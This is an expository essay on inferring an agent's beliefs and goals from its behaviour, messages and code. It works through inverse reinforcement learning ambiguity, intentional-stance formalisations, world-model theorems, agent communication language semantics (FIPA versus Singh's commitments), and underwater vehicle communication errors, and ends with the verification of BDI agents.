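- **A:** The vehicle believes that passes fail independently, and it wants at least a 0.85 chance of detection.
- **B:** The vehicle believes that every pass misses the same well-hidden mines, so that only the best pass counts, and it is content with 0.65.

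| Passes so far | Estimate and choice under A | Estimate and choice under B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60, scan again | 0.60, scan again |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.84, scan again | 0.60, scan again |
| 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.88, stop | 0.70, stop |
| 0.9 | 0.90, stop | 0.90, stop |
| New situation: 0.7 | 0.70, scan again | 0.70, stop |

An engineer who has seen only the first four situations can't tell A from B. They differ in their beliefs about how sonar fails and in their goals for how many missed mines are acceptable, but in those situations the two differences combine to produce the same behaviour.

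A single pass at 0.7 would distinguish these two explanations. If the vehicle scans again, B is wrong. Even then, the engineer knows only that a vehicle of type A has a threshold above 0.84 and at most 0.88.

### Explanations that no situation separates

In 2000, the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied which goals fit a given pattern of behaviour. They represented a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in. They assumed that there are finitely many situations, that the observer knows how every action changes them, and that the agent always acts optimally. Even with these assumptions, which make the observer's task easier, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward function that assigns zero to every situation fits any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal.

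*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) sorts such ambiguities by how much harm they do. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change what the agent prefers, so that ambiguity is harmless. Other ambiguities can be resolved by observing the agent in more varied situations. For example, a vehicle that follows a cable to its dock may have the goal of reaching the dock or of staying near the cable, and the engineer can find out which by moving the dock. But this works only if the agent acts optimally, and Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens without that assumption.

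Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a complete set of choices, called a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. An explanation fits if p(R) equals the observed policy π. They show that even if the observer knows π and the environment perfectly, every reward function fits with some planner, because a planner could ignore the reward and output π regardless.

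Three of the explanations that always fit are absurd:

- The vehicle wants nothing, and its planner is a fixed list of what it does.
- In each situation, the vehicle wants to do exactly what it does, and it picks the most rewarding action.
- In each situation, the vehicle wants to avoid exactly what it does, and it picks the least rewarding action.

The true explanation also has a mirror image. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite. Then

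$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

A vehicle that wants to find mines and always picks the best plan acts the same in every situation as one that wants to miss them and always picks the worst plan. Watching them in new situations therefore cannot show which is which.

One would like to dismiss such explanations as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that states an explanation, and argue that this doesn't help:

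1. Any explanation that fits is enough to generate the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
2. Each absurd explanation consists of the policy plus a few extra lines, so it is close to that minimum.
3. A reasonable explanation has to spell out the agent's real goals and biases, which takes more.
4. The mirror image costs only two minus signs more than the original.

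This part of their argument is not a full proof. A program's length depends on the programming language, and a language could be rigged to make the reasonable explanation the shortest. They claim the result for "reasonable" languages, a term that has no agreed definition.

Inverse planning rules out the mirror image by assumption. In its formula, an action becomes less likely as the product βQ grows, where β is the agent's reliability and Q is the estimated cost of the action. Reversing the signs of both leaves every probability unchanged, so an observer who takes β to be positive is assuming that the agent isn't perverse. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and hold that observation alone can't supply them. With a robot, the engineer has good grounds for the assumption that don't come from its behaviour. She knows that people built the vehicle to find mines, and she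 may be able to read its planner.

### Interpreting any system as an agent

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) let the beliefs vary along with the goal. Their observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, which is everything its behaviour could show. She then looks for an imaginary environment in which this behaviour makes some event, counted as success, as likely as possible. The environment represents the system's beliefs and need not resemble the real one, while the success event represents its goal.

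They find that every system, whether a washing machine or an underwater vehicle, has an interpretation under which its behaviour is a best choice. One such interpretation is trivial, because all behaviour is equally good in an environment where success never comes. If the system's behaviour involves no randomness, the observer can also interpret that behaviour as the only best choice, by supposing the system believes it will lose all hope of success if it does anything else. Random behaviour can't be the only best choice, because it is a mixture of fixed behaviours that would each do as well.

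This is a problem for attempts to detect agents by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for some goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg proposed a method of this kind, which starts from separate classes of agents and devices. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether such methods could distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle.

But ascribing a fear of losing all hope to a washing machine yields no new predictions, and neither does ascribing to a lectern a wish to stay at the centre of the civilised world. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework can't rank interpretations, and they suspect that the washing machine interpretation would rarely if ever be useful. Their theorem shows that a consistent interpretation is too easy to find to be evidence of agency. It doesn't affect Dennett's test, which compares how well different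 descriptions predict behaviour.

McGregor and colleagues also warn about inferring beliefs from actions. Suppose a vehicle wants at least one report to reach the ship. It has sent one and is 90% confident that the report arrived. The vehicle should still act as though the report had been lost, because its next action matters only in that case. An observer who saw it transmit again might conclude that it believed the report was lost, which is nearly the opposite of what it believes. McGregor and colleagues work through a case with the same structure and show that such an agent behaves as if it updates its beliefs on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded.

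### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds typed conversations. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whenever someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line from it. Its replies are as sensible as a person's. Block argued that the machine is not intelligent, because it only looks up its replies, and that intelligence must therefore depend on how a system produces its behaviour.

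Nobody could build such a machine. Even for AUVish's 13-bit messages, a table with one line for every possible sequence of ten messages would need

$$8192^{10} = 2^{130} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{39} \text{ lines}$$

A vehicle that responds sensibly to long and varied histories with an ordinary amount of memory must use a more compact method than looking up each response in a table. Its behaviour is therefore evidence about its internal process, if we know how much it can store. This evidence is weak for a vehicle with a narrow mission. A vehicle that reacted only to the latest message could easily store the 286-line table for the older six-slot language, so Block's machine is a realistic possibility for simple robots.

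To go beyond behaviour, Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, also consider the machine's internal states. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the rewards depend on a hidden state and the agent has only indirect evidence of what that state is. Their observer knows how each input changes the machine's internal state. She assigns to every internal state a set of probabilities for the hidden state, which are the machine's supposed beliefs. Her interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions:

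1. When an input changes the internal state, the assigned probabilities change as Bayes' rule requires.
2. The machine's output is always the best action given those probabilities.

In their worked example, the machine stores a single number between 0 and 1, which the observer takes as the probability that the hidden state is 1 and not 2. Suppose that the number is 0 and the machine receives input 1. The number then changes to 0.25. In the decision problem, the machine's action has left the two hidden states equally likely, and input 1 has a probability of 0.2 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2. Bayes' rule gives

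$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.25$$

so this step passes. The machine changes from one action to the other when its number reaches 0.1188, which is where the best action changes too. If the number had gone to 0.4 instead, the machine's next action would have been the same, but the interpretation would have failed. Looking at internal states can thus rule out an interpretation that the behaviour so far allows.

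Biehl and Virgo require consistency but not accuracy, so a machine can pass even if its view of its surroundings is completely mistaken. They also require exact use of Bayes' rule, which would exclude many real robots. But their conditions don't exclude Block's machine. Suppose each line of a vehicle's table stands for one complete history of inputs, and its designers worked out the best action for each. An observer could assign each line the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for that history, and the vehicle would meet both conditions. Anyone who agrees with Block would also want to know whether the vehicle calculates anything.

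### What an agent reveals when the observer sets its goals

An observer learns much more if she can choose the agent's goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is competent at enough goals, an observer can recover an accurate model of its environment from its choices.

As an example of their method, suppose the engineer wants to find out how often a report from a certain spot gets through. She orders a vehicle to go to the spot and send ten reports. It succeeds if it first turns to port and at most r reports get through, or if it first turns to starboard and more than r do. She repeats the order for every r from 0 to 10, each time looking only at the first turn.

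If reports get through 80% of the time, the chance that more than seven out of ten do is 0.68, and the chance that more than eight do is 0.38. A vehicle that always chooses the option more likely to succeed will turn to starboard for every r up to 7 and to port from 8 onwards. The engineer can work out from the switch at 8 that the true figure is between about 0.74 and 0.84, even though the vehicle hasn't sent any reports.

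The general theorem allows for imperfect agents. Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and let P̂ be the observer's estimate of it. The agent can handle goals of up to n steps, and its chance of success is never less than 1 − δ times the best possible. Then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The estimate is off by at most 0.06 for P = 0.8, δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 101 steps. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, the probabilities never change, and the agent sees the whole state and doesn't randomise.

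Richens and colleagues also prove that competence at longer goals is essential, because the choices of an agent that is optimal only for one-step goals put no limits on these probabilities. To choose the best next step, the agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to succeed.

The method was tested on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models still had a low average error, and this error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests the assumption is stricter than necessary, at least in a small artificial environment.

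The result is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's because the two start from different information. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the environment and has to find the goal and the planner, while the observer in the theorem of Richens and colleagues knows the goal and how competent the agent is, and has to find the environment. The mirror-image explanation is still possible, since a vehicle that wanted its reports to fail and planned perversely would make the same turns, but the estimate is the same either way.

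The theorem also establishes less about beliefs than its title might suggest. The observer recovers how the real environment works, and Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. A lookup-table machine like Block's would give the same answers if its table were well filled. If we assume that an agent acts nearly optimally by the standards of its own model, the same method recovers that model, including its errors, but we have then assumed that the model exists.

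*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the assumptions. The agent doesn't have to see the state of its environment, and it may randomise as long as δ is below one half. (At one half, an agent could toss a coin for its first turn and reveal nothing.) For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes shows that much simpler either-or goals are enough.

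The proof shows that we can learn about the environment even from an agent that can't tell one state from another. It works because an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach every state, so only the first turn requires any knowledge. The proof also requires goals about the real state of the world. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. This could easily matter underwater. A vehicle has to allow for silt if its task is to find every mine, but not if its task is to investigate every echo, and the two tasks may look alike in a mission plan.

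### Predicting choices in new conditions

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an observer can predict an agent when conditions change. They assume that the agent has a model of how its actions affect the world, picks the action with the best expected result, and is right about the results in the conditions seen so far. The observer also sees those results and can measure what the agent is trying to achieve.

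Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The AI is about to treat patients who take a second drug, which always improves their blood pressure. Working through their equations gives these chances of a good outcome:

| Conditions | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed so far, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, if the AI has model 1 | 20% | 80% |
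| With the second drug, if the AI has model 2 | 80% | 40% |

The observer can't predict which treatment the AI will choose. In the data, only two patients in five had good blood pressure to begin with, and the models make the same predictions for them. The models differ on how the other three in five would respond if the drug improved their blood pressure, which nobody has seen. The data narrow the AI's possible expectations a little. In the new conditions, it could expect treatment 1 to do at most 40 percentage points worse than treatment 0, whereas without any data the limit would be 100.

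The same reasoning sometimes allows a firm prediction. Suppose a vehicle chooses between slow and fast sonar passes, and the fleet is moving to a harbour where the bottom is always silty. On earlier missions over silt, slow passes succeeded 80% of the time and fast ones 40%. The missions over other ground may have differed in further ways, such as depth, so the engineer allows the vehicle to believe anything about how those would have gone over silt. If 90% of all missions were over silt, the vehicle must expect slow passes to succeed at least

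$$0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$$

of the time, and fast passes at most

$$0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.46$$

She can therefore predict that it won't choose fast passes. If only 20% of the missions were over silt, the vehicle might expect as little as 0.16 from slow passes and as much as 0.88 from fast ones, and she can't rule out either choice.

Bellot and colleagues identify two cases in which the observer can't rule anything out. In the first, the agent learns that something has changed but not how. In the second, the agent pursues something different from what the observer measures, and the observer has no information about how the two are related. The second case shows how much the bounds depend on their assumptions. The absurd explanations that trouble Armstrong and Mindermann don't arise here because the observer already knows the goal and assumes the agent is rational.

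Behaviour does not reveal some beliefs, even in familiar conditions. Bellot and colleagues prove that no one can tell from an AI's behaviour whether it believes that a person would have fared differently as a member of another group, a comparison used in one definition of fairness. The proof would also apply to a vehicle's belief about how its missions over silt would have gone over clean sand.

### A vehicle with one mission

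The Idaho vehicles satisfy few of the conditions that make behaviour informative. They accept orders such as "Inspect Unknown Object", but not orders about how many of their next ten reports should fail. A mine can destroy a vehicle, and a destroyed vehicle cannot return to any other state. The battery also limits how long a vehicle can wander, and Cifuentes warns that the extended theorem may be false for agents that have to achieve their goals quickly. An engineer who only watches ordinary searches learns isolated facts, such as that two passes were enough in one cell but a single pass was not enough in another. Several combinations of belief and goal can fit such facts, as the table of sonar passes shows.

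She can still borrow the idea of fixing the goal and looking for the point where the behaviour changes. Suppose the vehicle that rescans cells can be instructed to reach a required chance of detection. In simulation, she gives it two passes with detection chances of 0.6 and 0.7, then raises the requirement in small steps from 0.5 to 1. A vehicle that treats passes as independent will start requesting a third pass when the requirement exceeds 0.88, while one that counts only the best pass will do so above 0.70. She could not infer the belief from the same two passes when she had to guess the goal.

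The measurement depends on the vehicle using the requirement as she intended. If its program adds a safety margin of 0.05, the switch will come 0.05 too early and she will underestimate its confidence. She can check for this with a single pass of 0.7. Both explanations give an estimate of 0.70 there, so a switch at 0.65 would reveal the margin. She can't tell from the switch whether the vehicle calculates the 0.88 or looks it up, because both would produce the same result.

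## What a message shows about its sender's beliefs

An engineer can also try to learn what a vehicle believes from its messages. If vehicle 5 transmits that the object in cell (175, 35) is a mine, she will naturally conclude that it believes there is a mine there. Two 1990s languages for communication between software agents built this inference into their rules, so that an agent could use certain messages correctly only if it had the corresponding beliefs.

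The first was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. The second came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities that wanted agents from different makers to work together. Its language drew heavily on Arcol, which came from a French system for conversations between people and computers. The proposal to standardise Arcol, *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, describes the core of that system as a "rational unit". It is easier to assume that an agent is rational and sincere when one team built it to serve a user than when it comes from an unknown maker.

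### The conditions for informing

FIPA (2002), in its *Communicative Act Library Specification*, defines 22 kinds of message. The one for reporting a fact is "inform". Agent i may inform agent j of p only if:

1. Agent i believes p.
2. Agent i does not already believe that j has a view on p.

Agent i must also intend j to come to believe p. In symbols, the conditions and the intended effect are

$$B_i\,p \wedge \neg B_i(\mathit{Bif}_j\,p \vee \mathit{Uif}_j\,p) \qquad \text{and} \qquad B_j\,p$$

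Here B means "believes". Bif means that j believes either p or not p, and Uif means that j is unsure but thinks one of them is more likely.

The second condition exists because an agent can't rationally try to bring about something it thinks is already the case. It is weaker than it looks, since the sender doesn't have to find out what the receiver knows. Munindar Singh, a computer scientist and long-standing critic of the standard, overstates it in his lecture slides, *Service-Oriented Computing* (2018), where he says the sender must believe that the receiver doesn't already know the content. The condition requires only that the sender not believe that the receiver already knows it.

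The difference matters for the Idaho vehicles. The 2006 map cannot record what a neighbour believes, so a vehicle with only that map never believes that a neighbour already has a view. The vehicle therefore meets the second condition automatically, as a thermostat would, but it could never meet the condition on the stronger reading.

A vehicle that did track its neighbours' beliefs would face awkward restrictions. Once the leader had acknowledged the mine report, vehicle 5 could not inform the leader again just to be safe. If vehicle 5 broadcast the report to the whole formation while believing that vehicle 7 already knew about the mine, it would be informing every vehicle except vehicle 7.

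Under FIPA's standard rule for relayed messages, a leader that forwards vehicle 5's verdict as an "inform" must itself believe the verdict. The specification also describes a weaker kind of relay, in which the leader reports only that vehicle 5 wants the others to have this information. To send this, the leader would need to remember that the verdict came from vehicle 5, but the Idaho map doesn't record the verdict's source.

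The receiver may conclude that the sender believes p and wants the receiver to believe it too. Whether the receiver then believes p depends on how much it trusts the sender to be sincere and reliable. At least in theory, the standard separates what is true from what another vehicle believes, a distinction Horn and colleagues thought the vehicles needed.

### Why an observer can't test for compliance

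The definitions are binding, so any agent that uses "inform" must use it as the specification defines it. In *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, Wooldridge (1999) asks how anyone could determine whether a program that claims to follow such definitions does. In *Semantic issues in the verification of agent communication languages*, Wooldridge (2000) looks for definitions that an independent observer could use to settle the question.

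Suppose two vehicles transmit the same mine reports. Vehicle A marks each mine on its map and keeps clear of it. Vehicle B transmits a report whenever a sonar echo is bright enough, stores nothing, and travels over mines and rocks alike. Vehicle A seems to believe its reports and vehicle B doesn't, but the messages alone wouldn't show this difference. Watching the vehicles move would help reveal it, though many combinations of belief and goal can fit the same movements.

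Reading the programs may not settle the matter either. Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, argues that current theories don't let us uniquely determine an agent's beliefs even if we know how it is built. For example, if only mines produced such bright echoes, then under the possible-states definition vehicle B would know there is a mine when it transmits. By McCarthy's standards, B probably has no such belief, because ascribing it doesn't help explain where B goes. The specification's formula contains a symbol for belief but no rule for finding beliefs in a program, so two engineers could agree about every line of B's program and still disagree about whether B complies.

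Much of the software for building such agents did not address this problem. JADE was a popular platform for agents that exchange FIPA messages, but the *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* states that the platform itself did not explicitly take their meaning into account. At its most basic level, the add-on checks that a message has the right kind of content. For example, it blocks an "inform" whose content is an action instead of a statement. This check does not require any information about whether the sender believes what the message states.

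One solution is to limit the standard to agents whose beliefs are easy to find. Huget and Wooldridge (2004) apply automatic checking to programs in a language with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, where a designer can write down the conditions for each message. In *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming Language*, Vieira, Moreira and colleagues also define messages for a particular programming language, because there is no general way to attribute mental states to arbitrary agents. An engineer can then check whether "mine at (175, 35)" was on the vehicle's list of beliefs when it sent the message. But this requires the makers to open their programs to inspection, and competing companies that share a standard may refuse.

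### Defining a message by a public commitment

Singh proposes defining a message by what it commits its sender to. In an auction, raising your hand counts as a bid even if you only meant to wave to a friend. The auctioneer doesn't have to know what you intended, because the rules make the gesture a bid.

A commitment in this sense has someone who makes it, someone to whom they make it, and a group whose rules apply. An "inform" creates three commitments, which Singh bases on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that anyone who asserts something claims to be accurate, sincere and justified. For vehicle 5's report to the leader that the object in cell (175, 35) is a mine, the two definitions compare as follows:

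| Definition | What should be the case | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| FIPA | Vehicle 5 believes the object is a mine | Vehicle 5's program and memory, and an agreed way to identify beliefs in them |
| FIPA | Vehicle 5 doesn't believe the leader already has a view | The same |
| FIPA | Vehicle 5 intends the leader to believe it | The same, for intentions |
| Singh | The object is a mine | A second inspection |
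| Singh | Vehicle 5 believes the object is a mine | As for the first row |
| Singh | Vehicle 5 was in a position to know | Its sonar log and past reports, and someone with the authority to judge them |

If a diver finds a rock in the cell, an auditor with a recording of the message can establish that vehicle 5 broke its first commitment without knowing anything about its program. Under the FIPA definition, she still can't tell whether vehicle 5 did anything wrong, since it may have sincerely believed the object was a mine. If vehicle B happens to report a real mine, it keeps its first commitment but probably violates the FIPA definition.

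Singh's definition still involves belief, because one of its commitments is to be sincere. He grants that nobody can reliably check this commitment among agents from unknown makers, except by catching an agent in a contradiction or making strong assumptions about its design. The advantage of his approach is that an auditor can check the other commitments without knowing whether the agent is sincere.

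The commitment to be justified is too strict as he writes it. In his formula, the sender commits to the group that whenever it reports p in similar circumstances, p is true. A vehicle that mistakes one rock in twenty for a mine can't keep that commitment. For sensors, committing to an error rate would be more sensible, and an auditor could test that rate against a sample of past reports.

Requests can also create commitments. If the formation has a rule that followers carry out the leader's orders, the order "Inspect Unknown Object" immediately commits a follower to go. The order alone would not create this commitment. An auditor can check whether the inspection took place, and can find that the follower failed in its duty without deciding whether it ever had the goal of inspecting the object.

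### Why a receiver acts on a report

A defender of mental definitions can reply that commitments don't explain why anyone should believe a report. When the leader receives the message about cell (175, 35), it needs to know how likely the cell is to contain a mine. If vehicle 5's reports of mines are right only 17% of the time, as in the earlier example of an inspector that sometimes mistook rocks for mines, its commitment to accuracy doesn't make them more reliable.

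Commitments can make senders more careful if breaking them brings a penalty. A seller who gives false information may have to pay compensation, so buyers have some reason to trust him. The Idaho vehicles all belong to one owner and run the same program. None of them gains by deceiving the others or has money to lose, so the threat of a penalty gives the leader no reason to trust vehicle 5.

A supporter of commitments can answer that the leader should look at vehicle 5's record. If 40 of its last 50 mine reports were right, the leader can give the next one about an 80% chance of being right, without considering what vehicle 5 believes. This works as long as conditions stay the same. But if all ten errors occurred on stony ground, the average is misleading, and the leader should trust vehicle 5 on sand and order a second inspection on stones. An engineer who realises that vehicle 5 mistakes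 boulders for mines can predict this pattern before collecting separate figures for each kind of seabed. However, she could make the same prediction by saying that its classifier responds to anything round, without saying that it believes boulders are mines.

Before either standard was complete, researchers on underwater vehicles had doubts about reasoning from senders' mental states. *An Investigation of the Impact of Communication Strategies on the Cooperative Behavior of Multiple, Cooperating Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Turner and Blidberg, 1990) found that methods based on inferring the sender's intentions were poorly suited to the sea. A vehicle's sensors are imprecise and it seldom knows what its neighbours have encountered, so it can't model their internal states precisely. Turner and Blidberg suggested that the receiver interpret a message according to its own needs, and that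 vehicles follow familiar patterns of conversation. For example, a leader that has just ordered the inspection of a cell can expect the next message about that cell to be a verdict. They still thought that the sender's intentions affected what a message meant, and wanted conventions to replace only some of the reasoning about those intentions.

### How an honest vehicle sends or receives a falsehood

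A vehicle that never deceives anyone can still leave another vehicle with a false belief. The Idaho researchers studied how this happens. Coleman, Merrill and colleagues (2006), in *Identifying Error in AUV Communication*, follow a message from the sender through the water to the receiver. At the end of each stage they ask whether there is a message, and whether there should be one. (For the receiver, they ask about an interpretation instead of a message.)

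| | There should be a message | There shouldn't be a message |
|---|---|---|
| There is one | Failure if it is incorrect, incomplete or garbled | Failure |
| There isn't one | Failure | No failure |

False reports belong in the top left cell. They are easy to miss because they arrive when the receiver expects a message and have the right form. Coleman and colleagues describe an earlier language, COLA, in which the receiver checks both the form of a message and whether its content is acceptable. The receiver would reject an order to dive below the depth at which the hull collapses. A false report of a mine in cell (175, 35) would pass both checks, since a mine could easily be there.

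Suppose that there is a mine in cell (175, 34) and a rock next to it in cell (175, 35). Vehicle 5 inspects the mine and reports it, and the leader ends up marking the rock's cell as a mine. The error could have entered at any of the three stages:

| Source | Where vehicle 5 believes the mine is | Cell sent | Cell received | Cell the leader marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | (175, 35) | (175, 35) | (175, 35) | (175, 35) |
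| Channel | (175, 34) | (175, 34) | (175, 35) | (175, 35) |
| Receiver | (175, 34) | (175, 34) | (175, 34) | (175, 35) |

In the first case, vehicle 5 is wrong about its own position, so it sincerely reports the wrong cell. In the second, noise alters the message, and a single wrong bit is enough because 34 and 35 differ only in their last binary digit. In the third, the leader receives a correct message but wrongly believes that vehicle 5's positions are always one cell too low, so it adds one to the reported cell number. The first and third cases illustrate Coleman and colleagues' point that a vehicle with incorrect beliefs may send a wrong message or misinterpret one it receives.

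The leader's log is enough to tell the third case from the others, but not the first from the second. Asking vehicle 5 to repeat the report would help tell those two apart. If the answer is (175, 34), noise probably altered the original message, and if it is (175, 35) again, the error is probably vehicle 5's.

Vehicle 5 is sincere in all three cases, so it does nothing wrong by the FIPA definition. By Singh's definition, it breaks its commitment to accuracy in the first case and keeps it in the third. The second case is a problem for his approach, because a commitment is public only if everyone receives the same message, and here the vehicles have heard different ones. A vehicle close to vehicle 5 may record a true report about (175, 34), while the leader records a false one about (175, 35).

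Coleman and colleagues look for causes at three levels adapted from Dennett. They first ask whether a mistaken "belief" (their quotation marks) could explain the failure, which is the intentional level, and move on to the software and then the hardware only if that doesn't work. They compare this to helping a person with a behaviour problem by trying reasoning first, then counselling, then medical treatment. This order is practical because a message can correct a false belief during the mission, while repairing the program or the modem is more invasive. If vehicle 5 is wrong about its position, a new acoustic fix may be enough, but if the error returns an hour later, the engineer should suspect the navigation software or a sensor.

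This approach in effect treats a false belief as a fault that new information can repair. That makes ascribing beliefs useful in McCarthy's sense, though a wrong entry in an ordinary database would also count as a false belief.

In their example of a repair at this level, the leader corrects another vehicle's memory in its next broadcast. In the third case, where vehicle 5's map is right and the leader's is wrong, that broadcast would spread the leader's error to the whole formation.

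They also assume that one can examine each stage separately, but accept that a failure may have causes in more than one. This could happen with message anticipation. If noise makes the last digit of the cell's coordinates unreadable, and the leader fills in a 5 because it already suspects that the object is in (175, 35), neither the noise nor the suspicion alone would have caused the error.

To decide which failures to deal with first, the researchers rate each from 1 to 5 in three ways:

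- **Occurrence**, from once in 100 missions to 100 times a mission.
- **Severity**, from lost time to a dead sailor or a sunken ship.
- **Detection**, from failures the vehicles can detect and correct during the mission to ones that nobody ever detects.

They multiply the three ratings, so the highest possible score is 125. Sending a wrong message when one was due scored 100. In their simulations a vehicle's memory easily became incorrect, which led it to send wrong messages that could leave gaps in the search where a mine might remain. They estimated that the score would fall to 60 if each vehicle kept a map of the cells covered.

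The reduction doesn't mean that the risk falls by 40%, because each step on the occurrence scale represents about ten times as many failures but raises the rating by only one point. An undetected failure that sinks a ship once in 100 missions scores 25 (1 × 5 × 5), the same as an undetected failure that wastes a little time 100 times a mission (5 × 1 × 5). Few naval commanders would consider those two failures equally urgent, though the scores can still help a team organise its work.

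### Learning from messages meant for someone else

A vehicle can also learn about its neighbours by listening to messages between them. Turner and Blidberg point out that vehicles that communicate by sound can't avoid broadcasting, so any vehicle in range can listen, though processing every message may take more effort than it is worth.

Briggs and Scheutz (2012), in *Multi-modal Belief Updates in Multi-Robot Human-Robot Dialogue Interactions*, wrote rules for this and tried them on a small flying drone and a wheeled transport robot. The human operator orders the transport to go to a place called alpha. The drone overhears and records that the transport has the goal of being at alpha, and that the operator wants to know when the transport arrives. The operator then orders the drone to follow the transport. When he asks the drone where it is going, it combines the two orders and answers that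 it is going to alpha with the transport, although nobody told it its destination. It stores this as a fact about where it will end up and not as a goal, so it keeps following the transport instead of flying ahead to alpha.

The drone thus records another robot's goal and reasons with it, which is more than Horn and colleagues showed for the Idaho vehicles. But its rules make it record the goal as soon as it hears the order, before the transport has acknowledged it. On a channel that loses one message in five, the drone would sometimes ascribe a goal to a robot that had never received the order. Recording the goal only after the acknowledgement would be safer.

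The rules also make a robot too trusting. It believes everything it can infer from what it hears, and deletes any earlier beliefs that conflict with it. Briggs and Scheutz justify this by assuming that no agent lies, but an honest agent can still be mistaken. In the earlier case where vehicle 3 has found a rock and vehicle 5 reports it as a mine, these rules would make vehicle 3 discard its own finding, even if it was correct. If vehicle 3 drew only the conclusion that FIPA allows, it would record that vehicle 5 believes the object is a mine and keep its own finding, and could then correct vehicle 5.

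Briggs and Scheutz describe a scenario in which the transport claims to be at a certain place and the drone objects that it can't see the transport there. Their demonstration didn't include such a disagreement. They had planned, but not yet run, an experiment to test whether a human operator's team performs better when the robots model one another's beliefs.

### Protocols that leave beliefs out

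Many working systems define messages without referring to the sender's mental states. *A Compact Control Language for AUV acoustic communication* (Stokey, Freitag and Grund, 2005) describes a set of messages for underwater vehicles, nearly all shorter than 32 bytes. The messages are commands, such as "Abort Now", and data from common sensors. Vehicles from different makers can cooperate by using the same formats, without agreeing on what a sender must believe.

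The best-known recent protocols for agents run by language models take a similar approach. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, released in November 2024, specifies how such an agent requests data or actions from other software and receives the results. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, launched in April 2025, specifies the format of messages between agents and the statuses a task can have, such as working, completed or failed. Neither protocol requires senders to believe their messages. Google designed Agent2Agent for agents that keep their internal workings private, so a rule about beliefs would be hard to check, as Wooldridge and Singh pointed out in the 1990s.

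A status of "completed" is closer to a commitment, because the agent that receives it can check whether the work exists. But the protocol doesn't define what the sender owes if the status is false, which Singh's approach would allow it to do. The agents mostly exchange ordinary language within these formats, so one may well write that it "believes" a file is safe, or write out its reasoning. The protocol just delivers this text, and whether the agent has the belief depends on the system that wrote it.

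## Checking beliefs in a robot's program and estimates

Some programmers give a robot an explicit list of beliefs, so an engineer can look up what it believes instead of inferring this from its movements or messages. The usual design is the BDI agent, named after beliefs, desires and intentions. As *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) summarises it, the agent stores beliefs about itself and its surroundings, which may be partial or wrong, and updates them by perceiving, reasoning or receiving messages. It has desires, also called goals, and commits to intentions to pursue them. It acts by following plans, which are sets of actions that should lead to its goals.

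### A rescue robot's beliefs and plans

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a robot searching a collapsed building for a survivor. The building is a grid of squares, and the robot can detect the survivor only from the same square. They wrote its program in Gwendolen, a language for BDI agents. Each plan in the program has a trigger (such as a new goal or belief), a guard (a condition on the robot's beliefs) and a body (a list of what the robot then does).

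The robot has the goal of being able to leave. It keeps trying the plans for this goal, using whichever one has a guard that its current beliefs satisfy:

| What the robot believes | What it does |
|---|---|
| It isn't in any square yet, and some square is unchecked | Records that it is in that square and drives there |
| It is in a square, sees no human, and another square is unchecked | Records that this square is empty and that it is in the other one, then drives there |
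| It is in the last square and sees no human | Records that this square is empty |
| It is in a square and sees a human | Records that it has found the human |
| The whole area is empty | Records that it can leave |

"Sees no human" means only that the robot has no belief that it sees one. A robot with a broken sensor would therefore record every square as empty. The robot also records its new position before it starts the motors, so if its wheels jam, it will believe it is somewhere it never reached.

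### Checking every possible run

Model checking automatically searches all of a program's possible runs for violations of a stated property, so it can find rare faults that a few hundred simulations might miss. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes the standard method, in which the checker negates the property and searches for a run that satisfies the negation. Any such run is a counterexample, which the engineer can study to find the fault. If the search finishes and finds none, the property holds in every run.

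Model checkers often work on a simplified model of a program, which may differ from the program itself. Dennis and colleagues used Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which checks the actual program by running it on a special virtual machine that can return to an earlier point and try a different option. This is typically much slower than checking a model.

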